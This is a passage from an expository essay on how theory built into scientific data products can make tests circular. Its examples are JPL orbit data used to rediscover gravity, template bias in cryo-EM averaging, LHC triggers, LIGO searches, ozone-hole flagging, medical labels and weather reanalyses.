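- a single constant number for each body, which plays the part of its mass
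- laws that are the same everywhere, since the network receives only relative positions, and the same in every direction, which random rotations of the training data encouraged
- spherical coordinates and logarithmic scales, which made the pattern easier to learn
- a preference for simple formulas

The choice of bodies also involves an assumption. The team left out the lighter moons because they expected their gravitational influence to be small. That is sensible, but it uses knowledge of gravity and of the masses, both of which the method was meant to discover.

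Lemos and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that "there is no way to 'discover' new theories without imposing *some* constraints", and point out that even an equation of motion requires concepts of space and time. They say they could recover the law only by using Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and they present the method as a tool for scientists rather than a replacement for them.

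### Where the orbits came from

They are less clear about the data, which they call "observations" and "real data". The trajectories came from HORIZONS, an online JPL service that supplies the position of a planet, moon or asteroid at any time a user requests. They include Neptune's position every half hour for 30 years, which JPL calculated from its orbit rather than observing each one by telescope.

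JPL's *Description of Orbits and Ephemerides* explains how analysts use theory to calculate orbits. They predict future measurements using the best known physics, compare the predictions with the actual measurements, adjust the physical model to reduce the difference, and repeat. The resulting orbits describe all the measurements as well as possible, "assuming continuity of the underlying physics".

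Until April 2021, HORIZONS took its planetary orbits from DE430 and its longer version, DE431. JPL then replaced them with DE440 and DE441, according to its *Updating to DE440/441 Planetary Ephemeris (Horizons)* (2021). Park, Folkner and colleagues made the new pair the same way, by fitting calculated orbits to observations (*The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441*, 2021). JPL computes the orbits of other planets' moons with separate software, which takes the planetary orbits as given.

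In DE430 the main part of the acceleration of body *i* is

**a**ᵢ = Σⱼ *G* *m*ⱼ(**r**ⱼ − **r**ᵢ)/*r*ᵢⱼ³ + small terms from general relativity,

where **r**ᵢ is now the position of body *i* and *r*ᵢⱼ the distance between the two bodies. The sum is Newton's law. Even for Mercury, the planet nearest the Sun, the relativistic terms change the acceleration by only about one part in ten million. The network of Lemos and colleagues had errors of around 0.2 per cent, so it had no chance of noticing them. What it recovered was the leading term of the equation that JPL had used to generate its training data.

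Most of the Neptune record is calculated. Folkner and colleagues list 8,688 observations of the planet between 1904 and 2012, one of them from a spacecraft, whereas thirty years of half-hourly steps come to about 526,000 positions. A calculated orbit is smooth. Lemos and colleagues describe their data as noisy, but they added the random noise themselves during training to make the network more robust.

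The study shows that the method can extract a force law, and masses nobody supplied, from trajectories that obey the law. But astronomers record angles on the sky and phases of radio waves, at irregular times and from a moving planet, and the study doesn't show that the method could have found the law from those records. The study also adds no evidence for Newton's law. That evidence comes from JPL's analysts, who tested the law by fitting calculated orbits to observations. Their orbits match the inner planets to within a kilometre, which they could not do if gravity followed, say, an inverse-cube law.

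In *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides*, Zhong, Miller and Maggioni (2021) used the same kind of data, daily positions from DE430 and DE431 for the years 1500 to 1999, and they too call it observation data. The forces they learned from the first 450 years reproduced the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's theory can explain but Newton's can't fully explain. But the earliest planetary observation that Folkner and colleagues list dates from 1904, so the positions for the first four centuries are entirely calculated. Mercury's orbit turns at the right rate in those positions because JPL's equations include relativity.

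Comparing ephemerides from different countries wouldn't settle the matter either. IAA RAS's *EPM2021 and EPM2021H* reports that the Russian Academy of Sciences' ephemeris also uses relativistic equations for the motion of the Sun, the planets and the main asteroids. Agreement between the two ephemerides would be a good check on the software and the observations, but not on the theory they share.

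### How a fit can absorb an unknown force

If an unknown force also acted on the planets, JPL's fit would account for its effects as far as possible by adjusting other quantities, including the planets' starting positions and velocities and the separate masses of 343 asteroids.

A toy solar system shows what happens. Two planets circle a sun at known distances of 1 and 2. Gravity pulls them with strength *μ*/*r*², where *μ* stands for the mass of the sun. An unknown force adds a weak pull of *ε*/*r*, which makes the total

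*μ*/*r*² + *ε*/*r* = (*μ* + *εr*)/*r*².

An analyst who doesn't know about the second force infers a solar mass of *μ* + *ε* from the inner planet's motion and *μ* + 2*ε* from the outer planet's. Giving both planets equal weight, the analyst settles on *μ* + 1.5*ε* and publishes two orbits that obey an exact inverse-square law around a sun whose mass is slightly too high. The only remaining trace of the unknown force is in the *residuals*, the differences between measured and calculated values, which are −0.5*ε* for the inner planet and +0.5*ε* for the outer one. If the unknown force had fallen off as 1/*r*², the higher solar mass would have accounted for all of it and left no residual.

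A network trained on the published orbits would find a perfect inverse-square law, regardless of the size of the network or the length of the record. To detect *ε*, it would need the original measurements or the residuals, which are the differences between observation and theory. Such differences revealed the problem with Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century. Reanalyses, which are weather archives that combine observations with a physics model, raise a similar problem.

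JPL's orbits for the Moon depend on a choice between theories. DE430 includes friction between the Moon's liquid core and the solid mantle around it, which gives the best match to measurements made by bouncing lasers off the Moon. DE431 leaves the friction out because errors grow when it is calculated backwards over many centuries. Folkner and colleagues fitted both versions to the same data, and the Moon's positions in the two differ by less than a metre from 1970 to 2012. The difference grows further from the present. A model trained on the Moon's positions in the sixteenth century would therefore be learning, in part, the effect of including or omitting this friction.

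### Einstein from noise

The theory built into HORIZONS has survived centuries of testing. In some reconstructions, though, the theory is a guess about what scientists are trying to see.

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) produces images of frozen molecules such as proteins. The electrons soon destroy the molecules, so microscopists have to use a very small dose. *Real space in cryo-EM* explains that this leaves the images so noisy that information comes only from averaging them. *Emerging Themes in CryoEM* notes that the averaging assumes that all the images show identical copies of one molecule and that each image is a projection of it from some direction. The first assumption is often false, since most large molecules flex.

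Before software averages the images, it has to line them up, and one way is to match each image to a template. This can make the template appear in the average even when it is in none of the images. A well-known demonstration uses a portrait of Albert Einstein as the template and a large set of images of pure random noise. For each noise image, a program tries every possible shift and keeps the one that best matches the portrait. When it averages the shifted images, a recognisable Einstein appears.

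The effect is easy to reproduce by hand with three strips of noise and a three-pixel template whose first pixel is bright. The program slides each strip, wrapping round at the ends, until its brightest pixel comes first.

| Strip | As recorded | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −1, −2 | 3, −1, −2 |
| 2 | −2, −1, 3 | 3, −2, −1 |
| 3 | −1, 2, −1 | 2, −1, −1 |
| **Average** | 0, 0, 0 | 2.7, −1.3, −1.3 |

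The strips average to zero as recorded. After alignment, their average has a bright first pixel and two equally dark ones, which is the template's pattern. The program used the template to position the values but did not change any of them.

In general, let **x** be the template, **n**ᵢ the *i*th of *M* noise images, and *T*ₛ**x** the template shifted by *s*. The match between the final average **x̂** and the template is

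⟨**x̂**, **x**⟩ = (1/*M*) Σᵢ maxₛ ⟨**n**ᵢ, *T*ₛ**x**⟩,

where the angle brackets multiply two images pixel by pixel and add up the results. For any fixed shift the match averages to zero, but the program keeps the largest match, and the largest of several random numbers tends to be high. A single die averages 3.5, while the higher of two dice averages about 4.5.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, calculated how closely the average resembles the template. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). They proved that for standard random noise the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*M*. The magnitudes need not converge, but the face is recognisable even when the shading is wrong because phases largely determine edges and contours.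 For images with very many pixels, and under some further conditions on the template, the magnitudes also match the template's, apart from an overall scale. For other kinds of noise the phases may not converge, but they proved that the average still correlates positively with the template.

More data therefore makes the problem worse by sharpening the false image. In *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025), the same team extended the analysis to a method that repeats the alignment many times and weighs all possible shifts instead of choosing one. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026), Yin and Ling studied rotations and projections of point sets, which are closer to what happens in cryo-EM. They found that the average of pure noise keeps the template's principal directions, though it may stretch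 or shrink the template along them.

They also considered data that contain a weak signal of strength *η*. If the template is complex enough, this real signal can make surprisingly little difference to the average. The average differs from the pure-noise result only by an amount of order *η*², so a signal half as strong has about a quarter of the effect.

In 2013, a team published a three-dimensional structure of an HIV protein, and critics asked whether the team's images contained molecules or only noise. The same journal then published three critical letters and a reply, and the team stood by its structure.

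### Safeguards, and where they fail

In *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (2013), Chen, McMullan and colleagues name two accepted ways to prevent this kind of error. Microscopists can split the images in half, process each half independently and trust only the detail that both results share. Or they can align the images using coarse features alone, so fine detail in the average can't have come from the alignment. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory also recommend smooth templates and independent reconstructions.

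Chen and colleagues add a way to measure how much of the agreement between the two halves of the data comes from fitting noise. They replace the fine detail in the images with noise, run the whole procedure again and measure the agreement that still appears. If the ordinary agreement is *A* and the agreement with substituted noise is *N*, the genuine part is (*A* − *N*)/(1 − *N*). For example, if *A* is 0.5 and *N* is 0.2, the genuine part is about 0.38.

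The two halves are only as independent as the steps before the split. Software first has to find the molecules in each large image, a step called particle picking, and many laboratories now use neural networks for it. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025), in *Structure from Noise*, tested Topaz, a widely used picking network, on images of pure noise. They divided the images into two independent halves, let Topaz pick 100,000 "particles" from each, and built a three-dimensional structure from each set. The two structures agreed well, although neither half contained any molecules. Structures built from randomly chosen patches showed almost no agreement.

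In another experiment they used very noisy simulated images that did contain molecules, in this case an enzyme called beta-galactosidase. They trained one copy of Topaz on the enzyme and another on a ribosome, the much larger structure that makes proteins in a cell. Particles picked by the copy trained on ribosomes produced a structure with ribosome-like features. Its correlation with the enzyme's true structure was 0.08, compared with 0.24 for the copy trained on the enzyme.

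These tests were harsh. They used synthetic noise, and the pure-noise experiment used a more permissive picking threshold than the default. They show a human assumption passing from a network's training examples into a data product, though they don't suggest that most published structures are wrong. The usual check can't detect the assumption because both halves of the data share the same picker, and substituting noise after picking would probably miss it too. Picking without a template or a trained network reduces the risk but becomes unreliable when the signal is weak enough. Some researchers now skip picking and reconstruct a molecule directly from the full images.

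### When built-in theory makes an argument circular

Almost every data product contains some theory, so the presence of theory can't distinguish good data from bad. As with Kosso's telescope, a test is circular when the theory being tested is the one built into the data. Whether a file is suitable therefore depends on what it is used to test.

| Data product | Theory built in | Harmless use | Circular use |
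|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from a mercury thermometer | Mercury expands evenly | Recording the weather | Testing whether mercury expands evenly |
| Planetary orbits from HORIZONS | Newton's law with relativistic corrections | Testing whether an algorithm can recover a known law | Confirming the law |
| A cryo-EM structure aligned to a blurred template | The rough shape of the molecule | Studying detail finer than the template | Confirming the rough shape |

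By this standard, the work of Lemos and colleagues is sound as a test of their method, which is how they mostly present it. They also claim that the result shows the method can discover unknown laws from observed data, but showing that requires a dataset that doesn't already contain the answer.

As in Millikan's oil-drop experiment, measurements can depend partly on the theory they are used to test, provided the result can still contradict it. The equations JPL uses to compute orbits include two numbers, *β* and *γ*, that describe how gravitational effects combine and how strongly mass curves space. General relativity sets both to 1. An analyst with the original radio measurements can leave *β* and *γ* free and see which values fit best. This uses relativistic equations to test relativity, but the best fit could still be 1.1. An analyst who starts from JPL's finished orbits can only recover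 the values JPL put in.

JPL has also repaired a mistake of this kind by "rewinding" the processing, as Boyd recommends. For an older ephemeris, DE421, JPL used distance measurements to the Cassini spacecraft twice, once to help reconstruct Cassini's orbit around Saturn and again to find Saturn's orbit around the Sun. Systematic errors appeared in the residuals. For DE430, Folkner and colleagues reconstructed Cassini's path without the distances, then used the distances to determine where Saturn was.

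## What gets filtered out, and who writes the labels

JPL could redo its Saturn calculation because it still had the original distance measurements. But some instruments produce far more data than anyone can store, so software has to discard much of it within microseconds. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, is an extreme case.

### How a collider discards most of its data

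The LHC sends bunches of protons through one another inside large detectors, including CMS and ATLAS. The CMS Collaboration's *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) reports that bunches crossed about 30 million times a second, and that in 2024 an average crossing produced 57 proton collisions. Physicists call the record of one crossing an *event*, and the system that selects events a *trigger*.

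The CMS trigger has two stages. At Level 1, custom electronics accept or reject each event in about four microseconds, using only coarse readings of energy and of muons (heavier relatives of the electron). Level 1 passes on at most 110,000 events a second. A cluster of ordinary processors then analyzes those events in more detail, and in 2024 it stored roughly 7,000 a second. Overall, the trigger keeps about one in 4,300 of the events it receives and permanently discards the rest.

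Storing a random one in 4,300 crossings would avoid any theory about which events matter, but it would lose almost all the rare events. Suppose an interesting process happens once in ten billion crossings, or about every six minutes. A trigger designed to select it can store nearly every case, whereas random selection would catch one about every two and a half weeks of running. Physicists therefore have to specify in advance what an interesting event looks like.

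Most triggers apply thresholds to quantities such as momentum or the number of particles. *DECADE* (Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis, 2025) points out that trigger designers often assume interesting collisions will produce heavier or faster particles than ordinary ones. Some theories predict new low-mass particles, most of which these thresholds would reject.

Another common assumption is that new particles decay almost at once, so their products appear to come from the collision point. The CMS Collaboration explains in *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026) that standard triggers are usually inadequate for particles that travel some distance before decaying. This is partly because the trigger has little time, and software can reconstruct a track much faster if it assumes that the track begins near the beam.

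Physicists knew about this gap and added triggers to cover it. Some select events with particles that arrive late, and others select events with showers of particles in the outer muon detectors. But a new trigger helps only with future collisions, so if earlier runs produced long-lived particles that no trigger selected, the evidence can't be recovered.

CMS can also keep more events by storing less about each one, which physicists call *scouting*. They save the particles that the trigger software reconstructed and discard the raw detector readings. *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS* (2026) describes a planned version that would send selected Level 1 results from every crossing to a separate group of processors. Scouting leaves fewer events out of the record, but it makes the theory in the numbers harder to remove, because nobody can rerun the reconstruction without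 the raw readings.

### Triggers that look for unusual events

CMS has also tried to select events without specifying what they should look like. Its two *anomaly-detection* triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, rely on an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary events learns to rebuild them well, so a new event that it rebuilds badly is probably unusual.

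As a toy example, suppose an event consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. In ordinary events, *y* is twice *x*, and *x* lies between −2 and 2. A simple autoencoder that can store only one number per event learns to store *t* = (*x* + 2*y*)/5 and to rebuild the event as (*t*, 2*t*).

| Event | Code | Rebuilt event | Reconstruction error | Code squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
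| (4, 2) | 1.6 | (1.6, 3.2) | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| (10, 20) | 10 | (10, 20) | 0 | 100 |

The event (4, 2) breaks the usual pattern and gets a large reconstruction error. The event (10, 20) is far larger than anything in the training data, but it fits the pattern, so its reconstruction error is zero. Using the square of the code as the score reverses the ranking. Somebody has to choose between these scores, and the choice determines which event counts as an anomaly.

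CMS has used both scores. In 2024, AXOL1TL used one based on the squared code, to save space on the chip by leaving out the half of the network that rebuilds the event. The 2025 version uses the squared reconstruction error, according to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026). AXOL1TL is usually described as a network that flags collisions it rebuilds badly, which is true of the 2025 version but not the 2024 one.

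The CMS Collaboration reports in *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) that the two triggers selected more than four billion events for storage in 2024. Almost 740 million of these would otherwise have been lost because no other Level 1 trigger selected them. CMS has not yet reported a search for new particles among them.

People still made several choices that affect what these triggers can find:

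- **Inputs.** *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) lists what AXOL1TL receives: the missing momentum, up to four electrons or photons, four muons and ten jets (sprays of particles), each described by its momentum and direction. An oddity that doesn't alter these numbers is invisible to it. CICADA works from an earlier stage of the data, the energy in 4,032 regions of the detector, before any software has grouped the deposits into particles.
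- **Training sample.** Both networks learned from *zero-bias* events, which CMS records without regard to their content. This keeps theories about new particles out of the training. But "ordinary" then means ordinary for that detector in that period, and CMS has to retrain the networks when conditions change.
- **Threshold.** CMS sets the cut-off score according to how many events it can afford to keep, so the same event might pass under one budget and fail under another.

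The resulting selection is less neutral than it sounds. CMS found that both triggers tend to select events with many particles and a lot of energy, most of which ordinary triggers already collect. High-energy events are rare, so a network trained on typical events gives them high anomaly scores. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, counts it as a success that AXOL1TL tends to select events physicists would find interesting, such as those containing the Z boson. This shows that the score responds to real physics, but it is a little worrying because the trigger is meant to find what physicists would not have looked for.

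Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis propose a correction. Let *y* be an event's anomaly score and **x** the quantities that ordinary triggers already use, such as the highest momentum in the event. They replace *y* with

*y*′ = *y* − *Y*(**x**),

where *Y*(**x**) is the score that only a fixed small fraction of background events with the same **x** exceed. The trigger accepts an event if *y*′ is positive. Each event then competes only with others of similar momentum, so a strange low-energy event has the same chance as a strange high-energy one. In a simplified simulation, the share of the anomaly trigger's events that no ordinary trigger had selected rose from 83 to 95 per cent. The correction removes a bias that someone had noticed, and it can't remove one that depends on a quantity nobody put into **x**.

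ATLAS deployed its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, but according to Giacalone had run it at only 1 event a second at Level 1 and 0.1 at the second stage. The targets were 500 and 10 events a second. None of these triggers is running now, because CERN switched off the LHC for an upgrade on 29 June 2026. CERN expects to restart it in 2030.

### Searching with and without templates

Astronomers who look for gravitational waves face a similar choice, but they keep their data and can search it again. The LIGO observatory has one detector in Washington State and another in Louisiana. Both measure the tiny stretching of space as a wave passes, but noise hides most signals.

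A *template* search compares the data with waveforms calculated from general relativity, called templates. It multiplies the data by a template, moment by moment, and adds up the results, so a signal with the same shape as the template stands out. If the signal has a different shape, the search recovers only a fraction *m* of its strength. A wave's strength is inversely proportional to the distance from its source, so the search reaches only *m* times as far as it would with a matching template, and covers *m*³ of the volume. With *m* = 0.5, it would miss seven-eighths of the sources it could have found with the right template.

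A *generic* search looks for short bursts of extra power that appear in both detectors with a similar shape, without using templates. A search of this kind found GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected, on 14 September 2015. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) reports that the alert went out three minutes after the wave arrived. Within minutes, the same software had estimated a mass that pointed to merging black holes.

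Searches using templates based on theory found GW150914 in the same data as the generic search, which makes fewer assumptions, and their evidence was stronger. *GW150914* (2016) reports that noise would produce such a strong template match less than once in 203,000 years, compared with less than once in 22,500 years for the generic search's result. The template searches did not raise the first alert, which *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026) describes as unsurprising because the detectors had been running for only two days. The signal closely matched the form that relativity predicted, so GW150914 is poor evidence of how well either method detects unexpected signals.

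The generic search also relied on assumptions. During the run, both detectors produced brief disturbances of unknown origin, which the team called "blip glitches". The search put events that looked like blips in one class, events whose frequency rose with time in another, and everything else in a third. Merging objects produce signals of rising frequency because they circle each other faster as they approach. The rising-frequency class contained much less noise, so an event in it looked more significant.

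Abbott and colleagues also calculated the false-alarm rate without that help. To measure how often noise alone produces a match, they shifted the data from one detector by some seconds relative to the other. A real wave crosses both within about ten milliseconds, so any match in the shifted data must be an accident. By repeating this with more than a million shifts, they turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 67,400 years of noise. No accidental match in the rising class was as loud as GW150914. Adjusting for the three classes searched gives one false alarm in 67,400/3, or about 22,500 years. When they merged the rising class with the unclassified events, four accidental matches were louder than GW150914. With two classes left, the rate became one in 67,400/(4 × 2), or about 8,400 years.

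An unfamiliar signal without a rising frequency would have had to meet the less favourable standard, and one that looked like a blip would have done even worse. The time shifts are still a good safeguard, because they show how often a search finds a pattern in data that can't contain one. They would also expose the kind of error that produces Einstein from noise.

### The ozone hole: flagged, not deleted

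According to a popular story, a satellite recorded the Antarctic ozone hole for years, but NASA's software discarded the low readings as impossible, and NASA found them only after British scientists announced the discovery in May 1985.

The story has a basis in fact. Satellites measure ozone from the ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scatters back. Many vertical distributions of ozone could explain the same light, so the software needs typical ones to start from. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the software used 21 distributions, based largely on measurements from balloons and ground stations. The total ozone in these distributions ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the standard unit for the amount of ozone overhead. The software couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them.

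The lower limit had been used before. Kleespies, in *discovering the ozone hole*, recalls reprocessing older satellite data in 1978 with software that treated values below about 200 units as failures, because they were considered unreasonable for the climate. Scientists at the time expected ozone loss to appear first at an altitude of about 40 kilometres and the total to fall by only about 1 per cent a decade, so nobody was looking for a sudden loss over one continent.

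NASA kept the flagged readings, and its scientists noticed them. The team was months behind and did not process the October 1983 data until June 1984. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours and had analysed it within days. They ruled out a fault in the satellite and checked its values against the station at the South Pole, which reported normal ozone, about twice the satellite's figure. The station was wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, and its readings were later withdrawn. Correct readings from the next season arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

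Bhartia worked on the data, so he has a stake in this version. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, supports it, but relies partly on what Bhartia and McPeters told the post's author.

The repair was simple because the original measurements still existed. The team made new starting distributions by continuing the trend between the two lowest ones. For a total of 150 units, for example, this gives

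*p*₁₅₀ = 2*p*₂₀₀ − *p*₂₅₀,

where *p* is the amount of ozone at each height. The shapes turned out to be somewhat wrong, but the maps that NASA showed in 1985 differ little from later, corrected ones.

Human expectations affected the ozone data and delayed the discovery of the ozone hole by some months. Wrong readings from a trusted instrument at the South Pole also caused much of the delay. A model trained only on the values that passed the check would have learned nothing about the hole, but one trained on the original light measurements could have. The same is true of quality control in weather data. A flag does much less harm than a collider trigger because the original measurements are still available.

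### Expert grades and outcomes as labels

A filter determines which examples a model receives, and a label determines what the model is trained to predict from them. Many medical datasets use an expert's opinion as the label. For example, a radiologist grades an X-ray, and training rewards the model for giving the same grade.

Testing a model against a radiologist's grades measures its agreement with the radiologist, so the test can penalise correct answers. If the radiologist is right about 80 knees out of 100, a model that copies every grade scores 100 per cent, while a model that is right about all 100 knees scores only 80 per cent. Agreement with experts therefore can't show that a model has detected something they all miss. A model trained on the radiologist's grades may still become more accurate than the radiologist if the mistakes are random, because random errors tend to cancel out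 over many examples, but it will learn any consistent mistake as though it were correct.

In particle physics the labels often come from theory instead. CMS uses a neural network in its trigger to recognise jets from particular kinds of quark. Physicists trained it on simulated collisions, where they know the right answer because they wrote the simulation. To teach it to recognise heavy particles that decay into two bottom quarks, they simulated an imaginary particle with masses spread from 30 to 200 GeV (a unit of energy also used for mass). If they had trained it only on the Higgs boson, it might have learned to recognise the Higgs mass rather than the decay. Physicists can therefore design labels from theory to leave out an unwanted assumption, provided someone has thought of it.

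Labels can also come from what happened to the patient. The best-known example is *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021). In the United States, Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients, even when radiologists judge their knees equally damaged on the standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which dates from 1957. Either the extra pain has causes outside the knee, or the scale misses some of the damage.

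*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* summarises how Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in a questionnaire. The X-rays came from a large American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The team trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 others. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded, so its training still used some expert labels.

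The team then measured how much of the gap in pain each score could explain. In outline, they fitted

pain = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity,

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, and "severity" is either the radiologists' grade or the network's prediction. The coefficient *b* is the difference in pain that remains between patients with equally severe knees. If *b* is 10 points without the severity term and 9.1 with it, severity explains 9 per cent of the gap. That was the result for the standard grade. The network's prediction explained 43 per cent.

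The extra information must have been in the X-rays, since they were the network's only input. Radiologists had graded such images for decades on a scale that did not record it. The result also depended on who was in the dataset, because networks trained on less diverse groups of patients explained less of the gap.

The method partly guards against the possibility that the network might have detected a patient's race instead of damage to the knee. If its score contained only a clue to race, it would not predict pain among patients of the same race, so the fit would set *c* to about zero and leave *b* unchanged. But if the score combined real damage with a clue to race, *b* would be too small, and the score would seem to explain more than it does.

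Networks can pick up hidden clues in these images. In 2024 Hill, Koback and Schilling used knee X-rays from the same American study to train networks that predicted, better than chance, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knees don't record these habits, and the networks were instead relying on things such as differences between the clinics that took the images. Predicting an outcome from an image is therefore not enough to show that the outcome's cause is in the image, though this result doesn't refute Pierson and colleagues.

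People also choose the outcome, and they can choose badly. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* contrasts the knee study with work by Obermeyer and colleagues on software that decided which patients should get extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's treatment. Cost was a poor label for illness, even though it was recorded accurately and sounds more objective than a doctor's opinion. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients who were just as ill, so the software rated them as healthier than they were. Reported pain is also imperfect, since people answer questionnaires differently, but it is at least close to what the doctors wanted to know.

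### Training without labels

Many recent models avoid labels through *self-supervised* training, in which the model learns to predict one part of its data from another. It might fill in a missing patch of an image or forecast a sensor's next reading. Nobody has to choose the categories, so a mistake like listing Uranus as a star need not enter the training.

Physicists at CMS have shown how far a search can get without labelled examples. One of their methods takes two mixed samples of real events, one from a narrow range of masses where a new particle might appear and the other from the masses on either side. A classifier then learns to tell the samples apart. Suppose a fraction *f*₁ of the first sample and a smaller fraction *f*₂ of the second come from the new particle. For an event with given features, let *r* be how much more likely those features are for the new particle than for the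 background. The best classifier ranks events by

*L* = (*f*₁*r* + 1 − *f*₁)/(*f*₂*r* + 1 − *f*₂).

*L* rises whenever *r* rises, as long as *f*₁ is larger than *f*₂. So ranking events by how much they look like the first sample also ranks them by how much they look like the new particle, even though nobody has labelled any of them.

Vami describes a test that treated the top quark, discovered decades earlier, as an unknown particle. The method isolated it without labels. The unusual events had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and split into three parts, which together identify the top quark.

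CMS has also searched its data from 2016 to 2018 for new particles, using this method and four others. It found no excess above three standard deviations, the level at which physicists begin to take one seriously. In tests with simulated signals, all five methods were more sensitive than a plain search for a bump in the mass spectrum, but less sensitive than a search designed for the right particle. A search designed for the wrong particle did worse than the plain search, because selecting jets that split in two made it harder to find a particle whose jets split in three.

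All these events had already passed the ordinary triggers. To be sure the triggers had kept every relevant event, the team used only pairs of jets with a combined mass above 1,455 GeV. A lighter particle would not have been in the sample, so no training method, with or without labels, could have found it.

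## A test in weather forecasting: physics-model data against raw observations

Weather forecasting is the closest thing to an experiment on whether theory built into training data limits the models trained on it. Researchers have trained similar neural networks on two kinds of record. One is a *reanalysis*, a gridded history of the atmosphere made by combining past observations with a physics-based forecast model. The other is the raw observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and weather stations. Both kinds of network make forecasts that anyone can check against the next day's thermometer readings.

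The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has built AI forecasting systems that use each kind of data. Its AIFS learns from a reanalysis called ERA5, while its experimental system GraphDOP learns from observations. The two have similar architectures, according to *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024).

### How a reanalysis combines physics with observations

ECMWF takes in more than 20 million observations every 12 hours, but they leave large gaps, especially over the oceans. Forecasters fill the gaps by *data assimilation*, a statistical procedure that combines a model forecast with new observations to estimate the current state of a system. They call the forecast the *background* and the estimate the *analysis*.

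For a single temperature, the procedure looks for the value *x* that minimises a cost:

*J*(*x*) = (*x* − *x*_b)²/*σ*_b² + (*y* − *x*)²/*σ*_o²,

where *x*_b is the background, *y* the observation, and *σ*_b and *σ*_o their typical errors. The first term grows as *x* moves away from the forecast, and the second grows as *x* moves away from the measurement. The lowest cost is at

*x* = (*x*_b/*σ*_b² + *y*/*σ*_o²)/(1/*σ*_b² + 1/*σ*_o²).

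Suppose the forecast is 280 K (kelvin, about 7°C) with an error of 1 K, and a thermometer reads 282 K with an error of 2 K. Then

*x* = (280 + 282/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 280.4 K.

The forecast has 80 per cent of the weight, so 80 per cent of any bias in it carries over to the analysis. If the physics model always runs 1 K too warm at this spot, the analysis will be 0.8 K too warm. The formula treats both errors as random, so it does not correct for an error that always goes the same way. The result also depends on how much people trust each source. Swapping the two error estimates gives 281.6 K from the same forecast and thermometer reading.

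The analysis then becomes the starting point of the next forecast, which supplies the next background. Suppose the model adds 0.1 K of false warmth in each cycle and carries any existing error forward unchanged. Since the analysis keeps 80% of the background's bias *b*, that bias settles at 0.5 K, the solution of *b* = 0.8*b* + 0.1, and the analysis stays 0.4 K too warm. Where nobody takes measurements, the observation term disappears and the analysis is the same as the forecast.

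In practice *x* is a list of many millions of numbers, and estimating it uses physics in more ways. Satellites measure radiation rather than air temperature, so an *observation operator* has to calculate what each instrument would record if the atmosphere were in state *x*. Estimates of how errors are related allow one observation to adjust the values of other variables and values at neighbouring places. ECMWF's method also uses the physics model to connect observations from different times within a 12-hour window.

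Assimilation also excludes some observations. Alexe and colleagues explain that since the 1980s forecasting centres have rejected most satellite observations affected by cloud, because their models and observation operators handled cloud poorly. By December 2024, however, ECMWF was using cloud-affected data from nine microwave instruments.

### What models inherit from ERA5

Most leading AI weather models were trained to match ERA5, so a network that corrected one of ERA5's biases would get a worse training score. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows such biases in a map of temperatures two metres above the ground at one moment in August 2023. Compared with weather stations, ERA5 was too warm in the southern United States and too cold in the north. ECMWF's operational analysis had the same pattern of errors.

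Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *HealDA* that ECMWF's products in general share input data and have similar components, so the difference between them probably understates ERA5's true error.

But networks trained on reanalyses now beat physics models on many measures, even though a physics model helped to make the reanalyses. The likely explanation is the second term of the cost function, through which observations correct the analysis at every cycle. At one cycle every 12 hours, the analysis is corrected about twenty times in ten days, whereas a ten-day physics forecast runs without correction. A network trained on successive analyses therefore learns from a partly corrected history. It inherits the bias that survives the corrections, which is less than the physics model would accumulate by itself.

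### Forecasts from observations alone

GraphDOP takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts what the same kinds of instruments will record over the next 12. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as the next input. An encoder converts the observations into numbers on a global grid with points about 110 kilometres apart, a processor moves these forward in time, and a decoder converts them back into instrument readings. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual readings. Neither the inputs nor the training targets include analyses.

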